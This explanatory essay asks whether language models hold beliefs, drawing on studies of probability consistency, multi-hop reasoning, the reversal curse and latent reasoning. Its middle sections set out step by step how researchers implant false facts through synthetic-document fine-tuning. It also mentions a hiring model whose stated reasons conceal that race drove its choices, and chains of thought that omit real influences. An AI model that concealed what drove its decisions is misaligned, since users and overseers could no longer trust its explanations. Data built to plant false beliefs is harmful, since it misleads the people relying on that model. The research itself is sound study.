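Smolin and Wilder treated a model's degree of belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1, rather than assuming it was the probability the model wrote down. The written probability scatters around the hidden number, and the chance of a "yes" rises with it. They fitted these relationships on some cases. In new cases, they estimated the hidden number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

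When one of the most capable models answered two cases differently, the predictions put them in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, using the written probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing that came from using all the other answers.

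Weaker models were less consistent. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. They may still have had degrees of belief, since a person who dislikes gambling might do the same. Of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to switching from no to yes at the threshold in its instructions, and the small Gemma 3 4B was furthest off.

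These results are good evidence that the stronger models have quasi-beliefs and, if Goldstein and Lederman's test is correct, that they have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models believe anything. A table of carefully calculated answers would produce the same results. A more ordinary explanation is that, because all sixteen questions include the same patient's details, a model might work out each answer from scratch and reach similar conclusions each time. The hidden number would then describe what the model infers from those details, rather than an estimate it already had.

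The prompts make this more likely because they told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. To study the effect of this reasoning in two of the models, Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case five times without naming a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Decisions were also usually easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning.

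So the model's view of a patient partly takes shape while it reasons. In Audi's terms, before anyone asks, the model may have only a disposition to believe that the patient is ill, as Ines did about her out-of-date milk. This fits the formation requirement rather well, at least for these beliefs. The study can't show whether a model's choices would follow its stated probabilities as closely if it had to answer at once. It also doesn't test beliefs a model might have stored in training, such as that Paris is in France, which seem closer to what Ines believes while asleep.

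### Lying, being deceived and being conscious

Whether models have beliefs affects what we can accuse them of. If a chatbot tells Ines that the bakery closes at six when it closes at five, the chatbot has given her false information, but it has lied only if it believed that what it wrote was false. Block's machine could give her the same wrong answer without lying, though its programmers might be lying through it. Researchers who test models for lying therefore compare a model's answers under pressure with what it seems to believe when nothing is at stake. Smolin and Wilder think their results support such tests.

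For the people who run these tests, quasi-belief may be enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. If its choices depend on the applicants' race while its explanations mention only their experience, the employer needs to know, whether or not the states behind the choices are strictly beliefs. Blaming the model for lying, however, would seem to require both a real belief and an intention to mislead.

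Being deceived also requires having beliefs. Suppose someone plants a false review on a website, and a shopping agent reads it and orders the wrong kettle. The review misled the agent, as the swapped sign misled the robot. But if the agent has no beliefs, it wasn't mistaken about the kettle and, strictly speaking, nobody deceived it. Whoever planted the review did deceive the agent's owner if she believed what the agent told her.

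Crediting a model with beliefs doesn't by itself imply that it is conscious. Ines still believes that there is milk when she is in a dreamless sleep, and neither the intentional stance nor Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria refer to experience. Goldstein and Levinstein think that having desires may matter to whether something can be harmed, but they add that being harmed might also require consciousness. Some philosophers would resist separating belief from consciousness. If believing something requires being ready to feel convinced of it, as one might conclude from Smithies and colleagues' argument, then a machine that could never feel anything has no beliefs, even if a single number predicts its sixteen answers well.

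## What language models know and fail to infer

The models in Smolin and Wilder's study wrote out their reasoning before they answered. When language models can't do this, they often miss conclusions that follow in one step from facts they can state. A model that could state a fact but never infer anything from it would be like Numan, who can tell people there is milk but can't plan breakfast.

### With and without written steps

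Suppose a model's training text included two facts about obscure people: Ann married Bo, and Bo was born in Cork. Someone then asks the model where Ann's husband was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer, and they call Bo the bridge because he links the two facts.

If the model has to answer at once, it processes the question through its layers only once before the answer begins. In that pass, it has to identify Ann's husband as Bo and then connect Bo to Cork.

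The model can also write some steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. It might write "Ann's husband is Bo. Bo was born in Cork. So the answer is Cork." Every word it writes becomes part of the text it processes next. Once "Bo" is in the text, the model only has to complete a sentence about where Bo was born, which it could already do. Researchers can switch off the chain of thought in many models that normally write one.

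It is hard to tell whether a person, such as Ines with her out-of-date milk, already had an answer or worked it out on the spot. With a model, a researcher can ask the same question twice, once letting it write out intermediate steps and once not. If the model answers "Cork" only when it writes out the steps, it could make the inference but didn't already have the conclusion. In Audi's terms, it had at most a disposition to believe that Ann's husband was born in Cork.

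A right answer without steps is harder to interpret. The model may have combined the facts internally, or its training text may have mentioned Ann and Cork together often enough for it to connect them without Bo. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the United States just because her name and that country often appear together. They therefore leave out questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in training.

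Researchers also have to check that the model knows both facts, and they usually assume it does if it correctly answers "Who is Ann's husband?" and "Where was Bo born?" This check can also go wrong. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 pairs of documents that together answered a question. When the documents were in different languages, up to 33 per cent of the model's right answers came with a wrong answer to the question about the bridge, the link between the two facts (Bo, in the example above). Yet the model relied on the document about the bridge, since adding other documents on similar topics made it much less accurate. So a model can use information that it fails to report when asked directly.

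### The reversal curse and the two-hop curse

In 2023, researchers described a failure they called the reversal curse. A model trained on the sentence "Ann's husband is Bo" can't answer "Who is Bo's wife?", because it has learned the link only from Ann to Bo.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a simplified one-layer model. Training on sentences about husbands gives the model weights that lead from each wife to her husband. That training doesn't raise the right wife's score when the question is reversed, so every woman in the data gets the same score. In a real model with a billion weights, adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" raised the success rate on reversed questions from almost nothing to 50 per cent, even though these sentences contain no information about who married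 whom.

The reversal curse is easier to explain if a model stores its facts as something like separate sentences than if it stores them as a map, because a map that shows the way from Ann to Bo also shows the way back. Still, if a person was sure that Ann's husband was Bo but had no idea who Bo's wife was, we would wonder whether she understood what a husband is. The result with the extra sentences suggests that the model had the fact about marriage but had stored it in a way that worked in only one direction.

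*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports similar results. Researchers trained Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-4o on invented facts, so neither model could have seen the answers before. The models did well on two-hop questions about these facts when they could write out steps. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and they already knew the other. So they could combine facts in a single pass, at least sometimes, and their failures had something to do with how they had learned the facts.

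Models also fail to combine facts they learned in their original training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, gave Llama 3 8B questions that needed two, three or four facts. The table covers only questions for which the model got each individual fact right.

| Facts needed | Questions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,029 | 420 (41%) |
| Three | 807 | 477 (59%) |
| Four | 672 | 397 (59%) |

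### How a model can have a fact and be unable to use it

One explanation is that a model may learn to use a fact only when the fact's subject appears in the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using a small eight-layer model that they trained from scratch on meaningless symbols. They taught it many single facts and gave it practice at two-hop questions that drew on only some of those facts. They then tested it on new two-hop questions.

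| Had practice at combining the fact about Ann's husband? | Had practice at combining the fact about Bo's birthplace? | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect |
| No | Yes | Partial success after longer training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Practice with the second fact mattered most. Suppose the first fact is that Ann's husband is Bo, and the second is where Bo was born. When someone asks directly where Bo was born, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. When someone asks where Ann's husband was born, the model doesn't identify Bo until about the fifth layer. The upper layers then have to look up Bo's birthplace, which they learn to do only through practice with that fact.

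Zhang and colleagues solved this by making the model run its results through the same layers a second time. The bridge then returns to the lower layers, which store the fact about Bo and can now use it. Writing "Bo" on the page has much the same effect, which helps explain why written steps make such a difference. An eight-layer model of symbols is poor evidence about how often large models fail, but it shows that a model can store both facts perfectly and still have no way to get from one to the other.

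Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, further trained three ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights on new facts, such as that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could state the new facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Shi also tested them on two-hop questions, which require combining a new fact with a second one. The models knew 86 to 91 per cent of these second facts, so they would have answered 83 to 91 per cent of the questions correctly if they had always combined what they knew. They answered about 30 per cent correctly, compared with a little over half for questions using facts from their original training.

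When asked for the head of state of the person's country, a model sometimes wrongly named the head of state of her old country. In 25 to 56 per cent of the errors, it named the new country instead of its head of state.

Shi compared the model's activations at the words "the country she is a citizen of" with its activations when it read about Japan in a neutral sentence. The extra training had not brought the two any closer in the layers where the second step begins. The model had learned to produce the word "Japan" when someone asked for her citizenship, but in the middle of a longer question it still treated her as a citizen of her old country. When Shi replaced the activations at those words with the model's own activations for Japan, and changed nothing else, one model's success rate on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose to about 54 per cent, from between 21 and 28 per cent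 depending on the training method.

He then changed the training to penalise the squared distance between the two sets of activations, as well as rewarding the right word. The models now answered 62 to 71 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, more than they did with their original knowledge, although they had not been trained on any.

Shi concludes that the models' reasoning was intact and that training had stored the fact in the wrong form. Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, that the upper layers hadn't learned to do the second step. Both problems could occur in the same model, because they arose under different conditions. Shi taught new facts about the first step to models that already knew a great deal about Japan and could often use that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' model failed when it had never practised using the second fact.

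### Smaller and larger models

These explanations concern facts that a model has to recall, but a model might also fail to combine facts given in its prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. He tested them before any further training in answering questions or reasoning. In each prompt, he gave the birth years of three people, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked when someone in the second group was born.

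Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Most of the models did little better than that, though all of them could almost always repeat a birth year that the text stated directly. The best ones, standard-type models with 8 billion weights, scored about 50 per cent. A model would get that score by finding the answer to a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest, so even these models may have made the connection only one time in four. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences.

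Much larger models do far better. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large models whose weights are public, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, along with 16 similar chains as decoys, all three models combined two or three facts correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. When they had to recall the facts, they correctly answered only 37 to 64 per cent of questions that required two facts, although they knew every fact. For chains of four or more facts, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less.

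The large models can therefore combine two facts in a single pass, despite Allen-Zhu's results. Their difficulty is mainly with facts they have to recall, though recalled facts can still help them. On chains of six facts under invented names, Kimi was right 29 per cent of the time, and the other two models were at chance. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that the models could also use their memories, accuracy at six facts was between 36 and 71 per cent.

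The companies that make the most capable models don't usually publish the weights, but anyone can test the models' answers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked several such models questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing out any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent. The newer Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so newer models aren't always better at this.

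The three-hop figure for Gemini was measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a figure of 18 per cent without the filler. The numbers contain nothing about Tesla, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. The results show that a failure which looked general in 2024 was only partial in some of the best models a year or so later.

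### Making a model believe that cakes bake at 450 degrees

Combining two facts is a narrow test of whether a model believes something. A person who believes that cakes bake at a certain temperature will use this when she sets an oven, plans a kitchen or questions a recipe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how widely an implanted false fact affects a model's behavior.

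They used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Suppose the false fact is that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which this is true, with background and likely consequences.
2. A language model turns the description into tens of thousands of varied documents, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers.
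3. The researchers mix these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the target model on them, much as developers train a model in the first place.

They did this with 24 false facts, one at a time, in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. For comparison, they also tried two other methods, telling the model the fact in a persuasive prompt and editing particular weights directly.

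They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. First, they tested whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Second, they tested whether the model maintains the fact when challenged. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer with what it really believed, and they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Third, they used probes to check whether the model's activations for the false fact looked like those for things it had learned normally.

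The model trained on documents did well on most of these tests. It used the false fact in its code and estimates, and often defended the fact when the second model challenged it. The prompted model also used the fact in its tasks, but tended to abandon it when challenged. Editing the weights directly worked poorly on all the tests.

Longer reasoning also made little difference in a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason in writing. The researchers tried several ways of getting it to write more before it answered. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that many recipes use 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

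Not all of the tasks show that the model worked out the consequences of the false fact. The description behind the documents included some of those consequences, so the training text may have included a few of them. The model could also write out its estimates at length, so its success is compatible with the failures that occur when a model has to answer at once. But the documents probably didn't cover everything from oven code to maintenance budgets, and the researchers found that varied documents worked better than rewordings of the original description.

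The challenges are also hard to interpret, because the second model's arguments included real contradictions, and a model that nothing could persuade would fail Helton's revision requirement, as Sheryl does. But the challenges do show that the model trained on documents wasn't just playing along. If Ines supposes, to please Tom, that the fridge is empty, she will drop the supposition as soon as he asks what she really thinks. The prompted model tended to do the same, while the one trained on documents mostly didn't.

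### False facts that don't fit

Training was less effective at instilling some false facts, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the inverse square law. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with the text. Ben similarly says that the bridge is closed but drives towards it. On Marley-Payne's view, we could say that the model believes in the inverse cube law for the purpose of solving problems but not for criticising a text.

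The activations gave mixed results too. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true. In a harder test on a smaller model, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts by the same method, then looked for any single pattern in the activations that separated the two groups. The pattern they found identified most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones, such as claims about events after the model's original training had ended.

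This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts it stored differently. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. A person might also store a fact she found astonishing differently from one she found dull, and still believe both.

### Facts in the prompt

A false fact in a prompt is more like a supposition than a belief, as long as the model treats it as something the user provided. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe such facts instead. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact in a marked place in the prompt before its documents. They then put a new false fact in that place and asked the model questions about it.

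The original model's answers usually went along with a false fact but cited the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, 9 per cent of the original model's answers met this standard. This rose to 65 per cent after training with 100 facts and to 86 per cent with 10,000. When a user pushed back, though, the model gave up facts from the prompt more easily than facts it had learned from documents devoted to them.

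A model could also learn to stop mentioning the prompt without coming to believe anything. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger looked at which words the model's activations pointed towards while it wrote. In the original model, a false fact brought up words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, a false fact brought up these words no more than a true one did. This is better evidence of belief than the answers alone, though a person absorbed in a story can also stop thinking of it as false without believing it.

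In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that this training makes the scores harder to trust, because it targeted almost the same thing they were measuring.

### Three readings of the failures

On one reading, a model that knows about Ann and Bo but misses Cork has both the beliefs and the ability to reason from them, but can't use that ability when it must answer at once, much like Kate when she panics in the exam. Aristotle's stages suggest testing whether the model can start reasoning without further instruction, and in many cases it can. Any claim that an ability is masked needs independent evidence of the ability, and here the evidence is that the model succeeds with the same weights when it is allowed to write. The strongest support for this reading would be a finding that models with room to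 write can use almost any fact they can state in almost any inference.

Models don't quite meet that standard. In up to 18 per cent of the two-hop questions that Gemma 3 got wrong, it answered both smaller questions correctly. Meng and colleagues found that telling it to think step by step helped only partly with such cases. It did much better when they also gave it the smaller questions to work through. A defender of this reading could compare the model to someone who can do a sum but needs help setting it out.

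One could also say that the model can't combine the facts in one pass, so the lack of writing space isn't masking an ability. Likewise, if someone can multiply large numbers only on paper, the lack of a pencil isn't what stops her from doing it in her head. But she can multiply, and the premise requirement doesn't say that a believer must reason without writing anything down.

A second reading is that the stored facts are too isolated to be beliefs. They lack the inferential integration that Stich thought separates beliefs from subdoxastic states. Shi's new facts fit this description well, since a model could state that someone was a citizen of Japan while the rest of its processing relied on her being a citizen of another country. This reading would be strongest if models failed to use such facts even when writing out their steps, and if repairing the connection were enough to make models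 use them. Shi's repair meets the second condition, but the 2024 experiments count against the first, because models did use newly learned facts in written steps. Facts from a model's original training are even less isolated, since the model combines them without writing out steps about half of the time.

Stich couldn't explain why being able to report a state should go together with being able to reason from it, and these cases also bear on that question. A model that must answer at once can report a newly trained fact but can't reason from it. When the model can write before answering, it can do both, because whatever it reports becomes text that it can use as a premise. People can do something similar by saying a thing to themselves. If this is why the two abilities go together, a state that someone can report may be available for reasoning even if it is poorly connected to everything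 else. Saying things to herself wouldn't help Numan, who can't reason from what she says either.

A third reading is that recalling facts and composing them are separate capacities, and a model may be better at one than the other. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to. When filler preceded the answer and the model got the sum wrong, it had usually recalled both numbers without adding them, since its activations contained each number but not the total.

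If composing is a single general capacity, a model that lacks it should fail with facts of every kind, including those in the prompt, and practice with some facts should help with all of them. Most of Allen-Zhu's models fit the first prediction. But the large models in *ImplicitHop* composed facts from the prompt well and facts from memory badly, so they don't lack a general capacity to compose. Zhang and colleagues also found that practice with some facts didn't carry over to others in the second step. If composing is a capacity of its own, it seems to work better on some facts than on others, which makes this reading more like the one about isolated facts.

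The same fact could be isolated in one model and merely unused in another, and a single two-hop score can't show which is the case. A more useful study would test one fact under all the conditions, which are alone, in combination, with steps, with filler, and in the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion also depends on what a state does in producing the output, which may change with how much the model can write.

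### Where the reasoning takes place

If written steps let a model use what it knows, the steps might be the reasoning itself, or they might only report what happens in the activations. In the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) adds a third possibility, that the steps help mainly by giving the model more computation, whatever they contain.

Brauer and colleagues' experiments with dots and numbers support the view that extra computation matters. DeepSeek V3's score on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent when dots came before the answer. The dots can't have been the reasoning in any ordinary sense, or a report of it.

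Besides having extra time, the model was doing a hidden calculation that its answer depended on. Brauer and colleagues could work out the intermediate values of this calculation from the activations at the filler positions in 82 to 94 per cent of cases. When they copied these activations from one problem into another, the model's answer shifted towards the first problem's answer.

Wang thinks this kind of hidden activity should be the default explanation of how models reason. He also cites studies in which a model's activations indicated whether its answer would be right before it had finished writing its steps, and others in which changing a few activations improved its reasoning without any written steps. Models also often write steps that leave out something that influenced the answer. A person who has already decided to buy a car may likewise list its fuel economy and safety record without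 mentioning that she likes the colour.

Hidden reasoning may not follow the order in which we would write it. Liu and colleagues looked for the layer at which each item in a chain first became readable in the activations. In Llama 3 8B, on questions needing four facts, the final answer could appear in an earlier layer than the first bridge, as if "Cork" came up before "Bo". They suggest that the model recalls several likely items at once and then selects among them. If so, an ordered list of steps could misdescribe the process even if every step was true.

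The best case that written steps contribute to an answer comes from systems in which the answer has to depend on them. If a model writes out a calculation and a separate program carries it out, the written calculation is clearly part of how the system reached its answer. Wang accepts such cases, but says that to show the same for ordinary written steps, an experimenter would have to change a step's content while keeping the amount of computation the same, and see whether the answer changed with it.

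To do this with Ann, we could let a model write "Ann's husband is Bo" and then, before it continues, change "Bo" to "Cy", who the model knows was born in Derry. If it now answers "Derry", the written name was guiding its answer. If it still answers "Cork", it had probably found the answer already, and the sentence was at most a report. As a control, we could change a word that makes no difference to the answer.

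Brauer and colleagues also found that with filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in roughly the same order through the layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that the model worked out each step as it came to it rather than copying out a finished calculation.

Even then, the written words can affect the answer only by affecting the activations. Someone doing long division on paper also has to read her figures and think about them, but the figures are more than a report of her thinking, because without them she would lose her place. The written name "Bo" has the same use for a model that gets from Ann to Cork only by writing it. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't need such help when it gets from Tesla to radon without writing anything. If it then explained its answer, the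 explanation would be a report, which might be inaccurate.
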